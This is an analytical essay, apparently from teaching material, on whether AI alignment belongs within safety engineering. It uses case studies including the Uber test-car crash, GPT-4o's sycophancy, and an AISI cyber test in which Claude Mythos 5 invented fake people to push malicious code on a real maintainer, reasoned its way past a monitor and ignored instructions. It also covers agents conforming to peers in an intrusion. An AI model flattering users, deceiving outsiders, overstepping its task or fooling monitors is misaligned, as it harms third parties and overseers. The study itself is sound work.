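| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between "vehicle" and "other object" |
| 2.6 seconds | Classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Classed her as "other object" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Found that it could no longer steer around her, and paused for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

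The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, which made it bad at predicting her path.

Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve dangerously. During the pause, the software checked the danger and the operator had a chance to take over. But the operator had been watching a video on her phone, and looked up only about a second before the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because the two systems might have interfered with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with small variations, its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut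 the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The incident gives an alignment teacher less material than one might expect. The car was designed to avoid obstacles but misidentified what was in front of it, which is an ordinary failure of ability rather than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The pause is closer to the problems alignment courses study, because it was meant to limit false alarms but also made the car slower to respond to real hazards.

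A rough calculation shows how much the pause mattered. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 miles per hour). If it had immediately braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 miles per hour. She would also have had about 0.4 seconds longer to get clear. The agent-centred remedies are therefore worth having: keep an object's history when its label changes, expect people to cross anywhere, and brake for things the software can't identify.

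A system safety engineer would start from a constraint, such as "the car must brake for anything in its path", and look for who or what enforced it during that last second. Nothing did, because the software left the emergency to the operator, who was relying on the software to drive, and Volvo's system was off. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The division running the tests had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticized Arizona's light oversight of such tests.

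The system-level remedies are an independent braking system, a second operator or a reliable check on the first one's attention, and managers whose job is safety. They protect against software mistakes nobody has found yet, which better software could not do. Uber was testing the car because everyone knew the software still made mistakes, so the test needed this protection. An engineer who fixed only how the software handled jaywalkers would have sent the car out again no better protected against the next unfamiliar object.

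A system-level analysis can also miss a technical fault. An analyst who writes "wrong prediction" in the box for the perception software and moves on to the company's management will never learn that the program discarded an object's history. That fault was specific, easy to repair and present in every car in the fleet. The NTSB found it because its investigators examined the software as closely as they examined the company. Leveson would probably object to their listing the operator first among the causes, though, since Uber designed a job in which it is hard to stay attentive.

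### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In this field, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them.

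OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the mixture can do this. In a hypothetical example, the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9.

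| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Flattering answers score higher overall once user ratings count for more than a third of the total. Neither signal has changed, so a developer who checked each one separately would see no change.

The agent-centred explanation fits this incident far better than it fits the Uber crash, even though ChatGPT was mostly answering questions rather than acting over many steps. Approval was a proxy for usefulness, and training produced answers that earned approval without being useful. The remedy is to rebalance the rewards and add a test for sycophancy.

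An engineer looking at the whole system would be more interested in the week before the release. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although some of the company's researchers were studying related behaviour. Managers weighed the good results against the testers' vague doubts and decided to launch, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try updates early.

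The two explanations agree on why the user trial missed the fault. The trial was supposed to be an independent check on the training but, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked an answer when they read it. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the trial because of the fault. Safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure, and alignment researchers would say that developers had trained and tested on the same proxy. Only the expert testers were in a position to notice the fault, and OpenAI overruled them.

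A team that only repaired the reward would be ready for sycophancy next time and might release a model with some other fault that testers sensed but couldn't identify. If the team had only given testers a veto, they would have kept this version from the public, but the team could not have built a better one without learning why the model flattered people. Testers might also have vetoed harmless updates, since they can dislike a change of tone for many reasons.

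### Claude Mythos 5 and the software project

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to find out the most the models could do. They ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the test.

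In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently as a way into the simulated network. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who examined the code in a secure environment warned that it was malicious. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

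#### The test conditions

In its first account, AISI explained the incident largely at the system level and was frank about its own part. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The testers had accepted the risk with earlier models and admit they did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. This is the kind of drift Rasmussen described. General security monitoring of AISI's systems caught the agent. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran or told the agents to leave real people alone.

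Some of the tasks were also faulty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions in these runs prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, so an agent that obeyed them could not succeed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but notes that in some runs the agent misbehaved even when its instructions allowed a proper solution.

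One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

To address these causes, AISI is restricting network access, building monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

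#### What the replays add

The test conditions cannot be the full explanation, because the models behaved so differently under them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined. If those five had shared Mythos 5's rate, the chance of no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs would have been about one in 30,000. The faulty tasks may have been unevenly distributed, and a weaker model might fail to attack only because it does not know how, but the difference is still a good reason to examine the model.

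UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) investigates the model's behaviour, but maintains that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. During the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was deceiving "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, clear evidence that they were real should have stopped the deception.

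AISI and Anthropic each tested this by replaying the incident from various points, with simulated responses in place of the real internet, and changing what the model had read or thought before each point. The table combines Anthropic's results, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), with AISI's results from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

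| Start of the replay | Change | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | Its earlier reasoning mentions possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | The transcript shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |
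| Just before it submits the code (AISI) | 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer is a real person | Continued in all 25 replays |
| Just before it submits the code (AISI) | The same 16, and a section telling it not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

Information made a large difference before the attack but almost none once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of momentum. Directly instructing the model not to attack worked much better than giving it information, but it still ignored the instruction 12 percent of the time, which is alarming.

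Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16, it attacked when the researchers let it continue working. So it could draw the right conclusion when questioned but did not act on it.

When the model did claim that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. It pointed out that he used AI coding tools, as many programmers do, or that the date was 2026, which was the actual year. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they reasoned badly, but they don't have the training records that could confirm it.

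The behaviour occurred with more than one model and more than one set of instructions. In 100 similar simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and six other models in 0 to 8 percent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly wrote that the results it received were fabricated.

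The agent-centred remedy is better training, and there are signs that it works. Mythos 5.1, a later version, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 percent of runs, and Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer Anthropic models also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 percent of runs.

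#### What each explanation leaves out

An analyst who considered only the test conditions would isolate the network, which would have protected the maintainer from all seven models. AISI can do that because its tests don't need the outside world. A company that uses an agent to fix software or answer customers usually can't, so the model would still be ready to deceive strangers in those jobs.

An analyst who examined only the model would retrain it and then have to trust the result. The disagreement over Mythos 5.1 shows how little anyone can currently verify about such a result. This analyst would also overlook that the task was impossible, that there was no live monitor, and that the last safeguard was a volunteer who read the code carefully.

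The model's reasoning can even disable a safeguard that looks separate from it. Anthropic had found this in another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later checked the record with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors missed the attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A hazard analysis would have been wrong to count the model's caution and the monitor as two safeguards, and finding out why takes alignment research.

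### When do the explanations compete?

Often, neither framing fully explains an incident on its own. The attack on the software project required both an open network and a model willing to use it that way. Anthropic writes that its own earlier incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but also that Claude should behave properly when other safeguards fail. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* likewise reports that Anthropic blamed both security controls and the model's behaviour for the AISI incident.

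When causes combine like this, blame can't be divided into shares. If closing the network would prevent every such attack and a better model would prevent 90 percent of them, the network would be responsible for 100 percent of the attacks and the model for 90 percent, or 190 percent in total. It is more useful to compare the remedies by what each would cost, how soon it would work and what else it would prevent.

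Explanations do compete when they make different predictions about what would happen if one thing changed.

| Incident | Rival explanations | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | One careless operator, or a job that makes most people inattentive | Recordings of other operators doing the same job |
| GPT-4o | Managers ignored a clear warning, or testers voice such doubts about many updates | Records of testers' doubts about earlier updates |
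| Mythos 5 | An honest mistake about who was real, or reasoning biased toward finishing the task | Replays with plain evidence that the people were real |

Anthropic changed its explanation of three incidents in its own tests. In July 2026 it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. After replays and other experiments, it concluded in September that this reasoning had been biased and that the models were misaligned. It added that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The open network was still a cause, but the claim that the model had merely been misled was much weaker.

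The framings also conflict over who is to blame, and blame is harder to divide among several parties than causation. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

### Hindsight

The record of an accident nearly always contains both a component that did something wrong and a safeguard that somebody failed to provide. An investigator who looks for either will find it, and it is natural to stop at the first cause that seems sufficient. A programmer can stop at the discarded tracking history, a sociologist at the missing safety plan and a prosecutor at the phone, and each will have found a real cause.

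Commentators did the same with the AISI incident within days. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, called it "a code review story" and not primarily an alignment one, because a human reviewer, not an automated control, stopped the code. The news site Semafor emphasized that Claude should basically never lie or deceive under Anthropic's written principles, and concluded that the model can break its own rules. Neither had the replay results, which came out in October. The organizations involved were more candid than their interests might suggest. AISI, which ran the test, admitted that the test's design had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic, which sells the model, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

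Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose testers say that 10 of a company's 50 updates feel slightly off, and 2 of those 10, but none of the other 40, turn out to be harmful. After a harmful release, it seems that anyone should have listened to the testers, but the chance of harm when they raised a doubt was one in five. Managers who launched were therefore not ignoring a certainty, though a delay may still have been the right choice, because a week's delay does little harm compared with a harmful release. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had such doubts, so outsiders cannot work out the real figure.

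A teacher can reduce the effect by not telling students the outcome at first. Students could receive the AISI case as it stood on July 24, the day before the behaviour began, including the open internet access, the disabled filters, the faulty instructions and the results of earlier tests of the models. They would write down what might go wrong, how likely they thought it was and which single change they would make. Then they would read what happened. Students who chose a closed network would have to explain why five of the seven models did nothing wrong on an open one, and students who chose more alignment training would have to say how they would know it had worked.

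## Is one framing a part of the other?

Some researchers treat alignment as one branch of safety engineering, while others think that capable agents pose a new kind of problem that the older safety disciplines do not cover. Another proposal is to define AI safety by its purpose, preventing harm, and to accept any method that serves it. A teacher's choice among these views affects which topics students learn first and which ones they come to see as exceptions.

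### Alignment as a branch of safety engineering

At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, drew on Leveson's system safety to propose that researchers evaluate an AI system at three layers:

- Capability: what the system and its technical parts do when researchers test them alone
- Human interaction: what happens to the people who use it
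- Systemic impact: what happens to society, the economy and the natural environment

A capability test can measure, for example, how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether anyone believes the errors depends on who uses the model and for what, so evaluators also have to study users. Whether the errors damage public knowledge depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. In this scheme, a test for specification gaming would belong to the capability layer, as one part of a larger evaluation.

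Weidinger and colleagues collected the existing safety evaluations of generative AI in October 2023 and found few at the other two layers. They hoped their framework would bring together researchers who study ethics and those who study extreme risks, because newer models were raising both kinds of concern.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked for the same continuity in published research. They searched two databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. The search ended on November 1, 2023. It produced 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383, about one in seven. They sorted these into eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common:

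1. Noise and outliers in the data
2. Lack of monitoring
3. Misspecified systems
4. Lack of control over the system
5. Unsafe exploration, in which an agent does damage while learning
6. Adversarial attacks
7. Conditions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

The fourth type includes agents whose goals differ from people's preferences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends older work on technological safety, since aviation and nuclear engineers also worry about reliability, control and unexpected conditions.

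Their review is good evidence that AI safety research covers much more than human extinction, but weaker evidence about how much of the field is alignment. As they acknowledge, they mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much alignment research first appears. Searching for "robust" also brings in many papers on classifying noisy data. And similar concerns don't imply similar methods. Surgeons and bridge engineers both try to prevent deaths, but they learn different skills.

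The best argument for this view is that a wrong goal does harm only through an agent's access, tools and supervision. The STPA of the booking company included an agent that deleted data to clear an error message as one loss scenario among several. Alignment's subject matter therefore fits inside safety engineering, but its methods fit less well. STPA prompts an analyst to ask why the agent might choose deletion but provides no way to find out which goal the agent's training produced.

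### Capable agents as a new problem

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a later paper from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), divides the risks more sharply, into four areas.

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI system to cause harm | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system causes harm that it knows its developer did not intend | The system is an adversary |
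| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions in which no single agent is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar pressures |

An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to work about as well against such mistakes as it does against human ones, so they concentrate instead on misuse and misalignment, where a person or an AI system works against the safeguards. Their reasoning supports teaching the security mindset.

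The problem is less new than this division suggests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, whereas alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. For alignment researchers, the 0.1 percent of cases that failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9 percent. But the paper models this standard on safety-critical engineering, such as the certification of aircraft electronics and medical devices. Shah and colleagues also borrow from computer security when they plan for a model that turns out to be misaligned, treating it as an untrusted insider. However, the defenders train this possible insider themselves, which has no close precedent.

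A bigger difficulty is telling a mistake from misalignment, since the difference depends on what the system knew. Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly enough to include a bias instilled by training. By their definitions, Mythos 5's attack on the software project was a mistake if the model honestly believed the maintainer was a fictional character, and misalignment if biased reasoning led it to that belief. Anthropic first explained similar incidents in its own tests as mistakes, and took about two months to attribute them to misalignment. Students who learn separate methods for mistakes and misalignment would also need to know what to do while the explanation could still change.

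### Defining the field by its purpose

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue against making the field a branch of safety engineering in four steps:

1. Safety engineers also aim to reduce harm. If that shared aim were all that made AI safety a branch of their discipline, the claim would add nothing to the broader definition.
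2. The claim must therefore be about methods. Work would count as AI safety only so far as it applied the methods of safety engineering to AI.
3. Some central work doesn't use those methods, including arguments about instrumental convergence, philosophical work on which values to align AI with, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.
4. A definition that excludes this work explains the field badly. It would also lead funders and governments to overlook useful projects and experts.

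They reject a definition based on future catastrophes for similar reasons. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on present models, and present and future harms can share a cause. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

The third step is the weakest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves count research on misspecified rewards as hazard identification, a standard engineering task. An argument that many kinds of agent would resist being switched off also identifies a hazard, though without an experiment. A licensing rule resembles what a regulator does in Leveson's safety control structure. Safety engineering leaves out a great deal if it means failure rates and component tests, but much less if it means Leveson's version. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also write that harms from autonomous agents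 have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. That is true of fault trees, but STPA-Sec already covers deliberate attacks.

It is also unclear how many people hold the view they reject. They think Weidinger and colleagues suggest it, but that group described its approach only as inspired by system safety.

For the fourth step, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. One chooses projects purely by how much harm it expects them to prevent. Another does the same but considers only engineering projects. The restriction can't help if both judge perfectly, because removing options never improves a perfect choice, but it can help real funders, who make mistakes.

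Suppose a funder can award grants to 30 of 100 proposals. Forty proposals use engineering methods, and 20 of those would succeed. Of the other 60, 15 would succeed.

| Funder's judgment | Average successes, choosing from all proposals | Average successes, choosing only from engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 20 |
| No better than chance | 10.5 | 15 |

In this example, the restriction helps the second funder because an engineering method is a good sign that a project will succeed. Nobody has shown that this is true of AI safety, so the example does not justify the restriction. But it shows that the argument depends on how well people can judge projects, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not examine.

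They admit that their definition leaves some questions about who may legitimately hold power outside AI safety, because these are not naturally questions about harm. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend that AI companies stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and that researchers who study AI deception learn from research on misinformation.

### What does "sociotechnical alignment" mean?

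The phrase "sociotechnical alignment" joins the vocabulary of both sides, but it may not settle their dispute, because it can carry many meanings, as the survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* shows. For the survey, Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska started with 37,260 abstracts from an archive of research on language technology. They used keywords, software and human readers to narrow these to 281 papers from 2022 to 2025, then grouped the papers by what each treated as alignment.

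| Meaning of alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Satisfying people's preferences | 75 |
| Fitting values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety constraints | 32 |
| Suiting a particular user | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Being factual and consistent | 17 |

When readers labelled the behaviour that each paper wanted from an AI system, the label they used most often was "underspecified".

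All seven meanings concern how a model behaves, not the staffing, budgets or permissions that Dobbe includes when he treats safety as a property of the whole system. A teacher who searched for readings on "sociotechnical alignment" could therefore assemble an agent-centred course by accident. This risk is probably smaller than the survey suggests, because an archive of language research will contain few studies of organizations. A paper could also qualify for the survey by matching any two of seven keywords, so many of the 281 papers may never use the phrase.

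### Gradual disempowerment

Some harms are difficult for both framings. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025), describes how people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling.

Their argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but these institutions also depend on human work. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of economic output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. A government that taxes its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens productive and cooperative.

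If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need of its citizens. Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a state could tax AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all of this can happen even while each AI system does what its owner asks.

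Alignment researchers looking for an agent with the wrong goal would not find one here. Safety engineers would do somewhat better, since they already study feedback, incentives and drift. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives them a condition to check, namely whether people still have practical ways to contest or replace the systems they depend on. An engineer could turn this into a safety constraint for a tax office, such as "staff must be able to assess taxes without the AI system". But nobody has the authority to enforce such a constraint on a whole economy, and the voters and consumers at the top of its control structure are the ones losing control.

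Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers the scenario unlikely. He objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who organize and fight back. Expectations alone can change events, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes customers to withdraw their money. His objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder.

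A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Let *x* be the share of their original influence that people still have. Each year they lose 5 percent of what is left and win back 4 percent of what they have lost so far:

next year's *x* = *x* − 0.05*x* + 0.04(1 − *x*)

The decline stops when losses equal gains, at *x* = 0.04 ÷ 0.09, or about 44 percent. Now suppose that people also become less able to resist as they lose influence:

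next year's *x* = *x* − 0.05*x* + 0.04*x*(1 − *x*)

In this version the gains are always smaller than the losses, so *x* falls toward zero. The percentages are invented, but the example shows what evidence would help. Historians could examine whether groups that lost their economic importance kept winning political fights. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

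### Failures among many agents

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that agents that are each aligned need not be aligned as a group. He reviews several experiments from 2026. In one, agents that each started with a default opinion conformed to one another until the population held the opposite opinion. In another, agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting goals once they could talk privately, though agents that discussed colluding did not always do so. In a third, changing the order in which agents interacted could change the group's decision, even with the same models and instructions.

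None of these experiments established that the agents were fully aligned to begin with, as Großmann acknowledges. They show that good behaviour by one agent is weak evidence about a group, but not that perfect agents would fail together. Another version of the study by Shen and colleagues, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), suggests one way a group can behave worse than a single agent. Single agents more often refused a harmful task, whereas in a team one agent made a proposal and specialists then improved it.

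Conformity has also appeared outside the laboratory. Großmann quotes an agent involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Safety engineers would not be surprised that a system of aligned agents can be misaligned, because a system of safe components can be unsafe. They respond by analysing the larger system, which works when somebody controls that system. Suppose two car rental firms each use an agent to set prices, and each agent learns that it earns more when it follows the other's increases. Customers pay more, although both agents are doing what their owners want. Neither firm can analyse the other's agent, and a competition regulator may see only the prices.

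Großmann discusses a proposal to test the rules around a group of agents as well as the agents themselves. Researchers would give the agents a shared resource, such as computing time, and see whether monitoring, penalties and repairs stop them from using it up. This test combines the two framings well because it varies the rules and measures how the agents respond.

### What order should a course follow?

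Each view suggests a different order of topics.

| View | Start with | Then | Risk for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is part of safety engineering | Hazards and control structures | Wrong goals, as one cause of unsafe actions | They learn about training too late to study it properly |
| Capable agents are a new problem | Wrong goals and deception | Oversight, monitoring and security | They treat institutions as background |
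| AI safety is all work that reduces harm | A survey of present and future harms | The methods that suit each harm | They learn a little about many methods |

The last row is the least certain, because a definition of a field determines what belongs in it but not what to teach first. Weidinger and colleagues say that their three layers have no fixed order, so a teacher could use them and still begin with the model.

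When a course starts from a single agent, the harms it is most likely to leave out are those that involve many agents or whole institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, concentrates on single agents to limit its scope and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution and a single developer can do little about them. Both limits are sensible for one publication, but a course that adopts them may never return to these harms.

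Gradual disempowerment would also make a poor first topic. Students first need to understand feedback and drift, which system-level courses teach, and how an optimizer exploits a proxy, which alignment courses teach, to follow the argument.

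## How do existing courses combine the two?

A teacher who wants students to learn both framings can join them in three ways:

- Separate units: students learn each framing in its own weeks and make most of the connections themselves.
- A container: one framing supplies the outline of the course, and the other has a place inside it. For example, a wrong goal becomes one kind of hazard.
- A shared case: students study one system from both sides, from the first week to the last.

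The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, built an early course that taught one subject within the framework of the other. Hendrycks's later textbook and a Harvard course cover the two in separate units. A short course in Japan came closer to using both in a single analysis in its final project, though each team chose its own topic.

### Risk analysis as the container

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety announced *Introduction to ML Safety*, a course for people who already know machine learning (ML). Most existing material took the Center's worry about human extinction for granted, and the Center wanted to reach researchers who might not share it. The course's *Schedule* lists 23 lectures.

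| Part | Lectures | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 | Introduction, review of deep learning |
| Safety engineering | 3 | Parts of a risk, accident models, rare and extreme events |
| Robustness | 2 | Deliberate attacks, unfamiliar conditions |
| Monitoring | 5 | Anomalies, uncertainty, transparency, hidden functions, emergent behaviour |
| Alignment | 3 | Honesty, limiting the search for power, machine ethics |
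| Systemic safety | 3 | Forecasting, defence against cyberattacks, cooperation |
| Existential risk | 5 | Arguments, possible catastrophes, safety versus capability, evolution, review |

The Center started with safety engineering because nobody knows which older safety problem AI most resembles. It reasoned that students should begin with lessons that have held in many industries, including some that face intelligent opponents, such as computer security.

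One equation connects the parts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Suppose an agent tries to delete data it shouldn't in one task out of 1,000. In a tenth of those cases it can reach live data, and a fifth of the live data has no backup. Over 50,000 tasks, the company should expect one permanent loss:

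50,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

Halving any of the three fractions halves the expected loss, so students can compare better training with narrower access or more backups. This comparison is the attraction of a container. But multiplying the fractions assumes that the agent's goal doesn't affect its access. An agent with a worse goal may increase its own access, for example by using a password it finds.

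The assignments connect the parts less well than the equation does. In the robustness, monitoring and alignment parts, students write programs, for example to detect anomalies or to find hidden functions an attacker has planted in a model. In the safety engineering part they only answer written questions, so they read about working on systems without practising it.

The Center first tried the course in summer 2022 as part of a full-time programme, mostly for undergraduates, that also taught machine learning from the basics. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (Woodside, 2022) reports that more than 450 people applied, just over 100 got a place and 63 graduated. All 63 completed an anonymous survey, which was required for their final payment. In it, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important.

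Everyone surveyed responded, but the survey left out the 41 students who dropped out. If none of them had changed their minds, the share who did would fall from 70 percent to 42 percent. The question also measured graduates' opinions, not their ability to analyse a system.

Woodside also found that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three because the deep learning material was so hard. If they gave equal time to each of the 21 lectures after the background part, the three on safety engineering got about two days. The eight-week online version described in *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023) partly solved this by admitting students with a background in deep learning.

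### An engineer's review

An oil and gas engineer with no machine learning experience reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* after watching the videos and looking through the review questions. The engineer praises its practical approach and its use of established safety principles. The main criticism is that many topics seem poorly connected to their own part of the course and to ML safety as a whole.

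STAMP is the clearest example. The lecture on accident models explains it, but the reviewer found it nowhere else in the course, and the published *Schedule* lists it only under that lecture. Students therefore learn that safety is a control problem, then spend five lectures on monitoring without having to say who receives the monitor's warnings or what that person can do about them.

The reviewer also doubted that STAMP was relevant to ML safety, because there had not yet been a large AI accident to investigate. This objection is weaker, since the NTSB had published its report on the Uber test car crash in 2019, and analysts can apply STAMP through STPA before any accident happens. The better criticism is that the course never asked students to use STAMP.

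Another disagreement was about the bow tie diagram. The course put monitoring on the right-hand side, among the measures that limit damage. The reviewer thought it belonged on the prevention side, and compared it to a wet-floor alarm, which doesn't make a fall hurt less but warns people to walk around the water. Woodside, who helped to create the course, replied in the review that a monitor can detect a dangerous situation and stop people from using an AI system in it, which also sounds like prevention.

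Where monitoring belongs in the diagram depends on the event at the centre. Suppose a cloud provider holds every deletion for 48 hours, and an alert reaches a developer during that time. The alert limits the damage if the central event is the agent's command to delete, but prevents the event if it is the permanent loss of data. A class could settle this in minutes for a particular system, but it is hard to settle for "AI" in general.

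The reviewer also could not see how better defence against cyberattacks would help to align AI with human values. Woodside answered that someone could steal a careful developer's model and use it carelessly. The reviewer, though an engineer, was judging a system-level topic by an agent-centred standard. An overall framework does little for students who already see the subject differently, unless the teacher keeps returning to that framework.

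This review is one person's opinion, and the reviewer did not do the programming assignments. It is useful evidence of how well the lectures fit together, but not of how much students learned.

### Separate chapters in a textbook

Hendrycks wrote his textbook for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates in several subjects, including AI policy and ethics. It covers both framings at length, with 61 pages on single-agent safety, 62 on safety engineering and 41 on complex systems. Another 214 pages on ethics and society include chapters on collective action and governance.

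The order is also different. In the earlier course, students first learned to divide a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which gave them a reason to study monitoring, robustness and alignment separately. The textbook covers those three topics first, in the chapter on single agents, and introduces the division of risk only in the next chapter, so the division no longer organises the three topics.

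Separate chapters let a policy teacher assign governance without the mathematics and a computer science teacher start with models, but they are also easy to drop. The course website describes a newer, shorter version with three modules: one on what AI can do and what drives its progress, one on its major risks, and one on governance. Those modules may include some safety engineering, but it no longer has its own unit.

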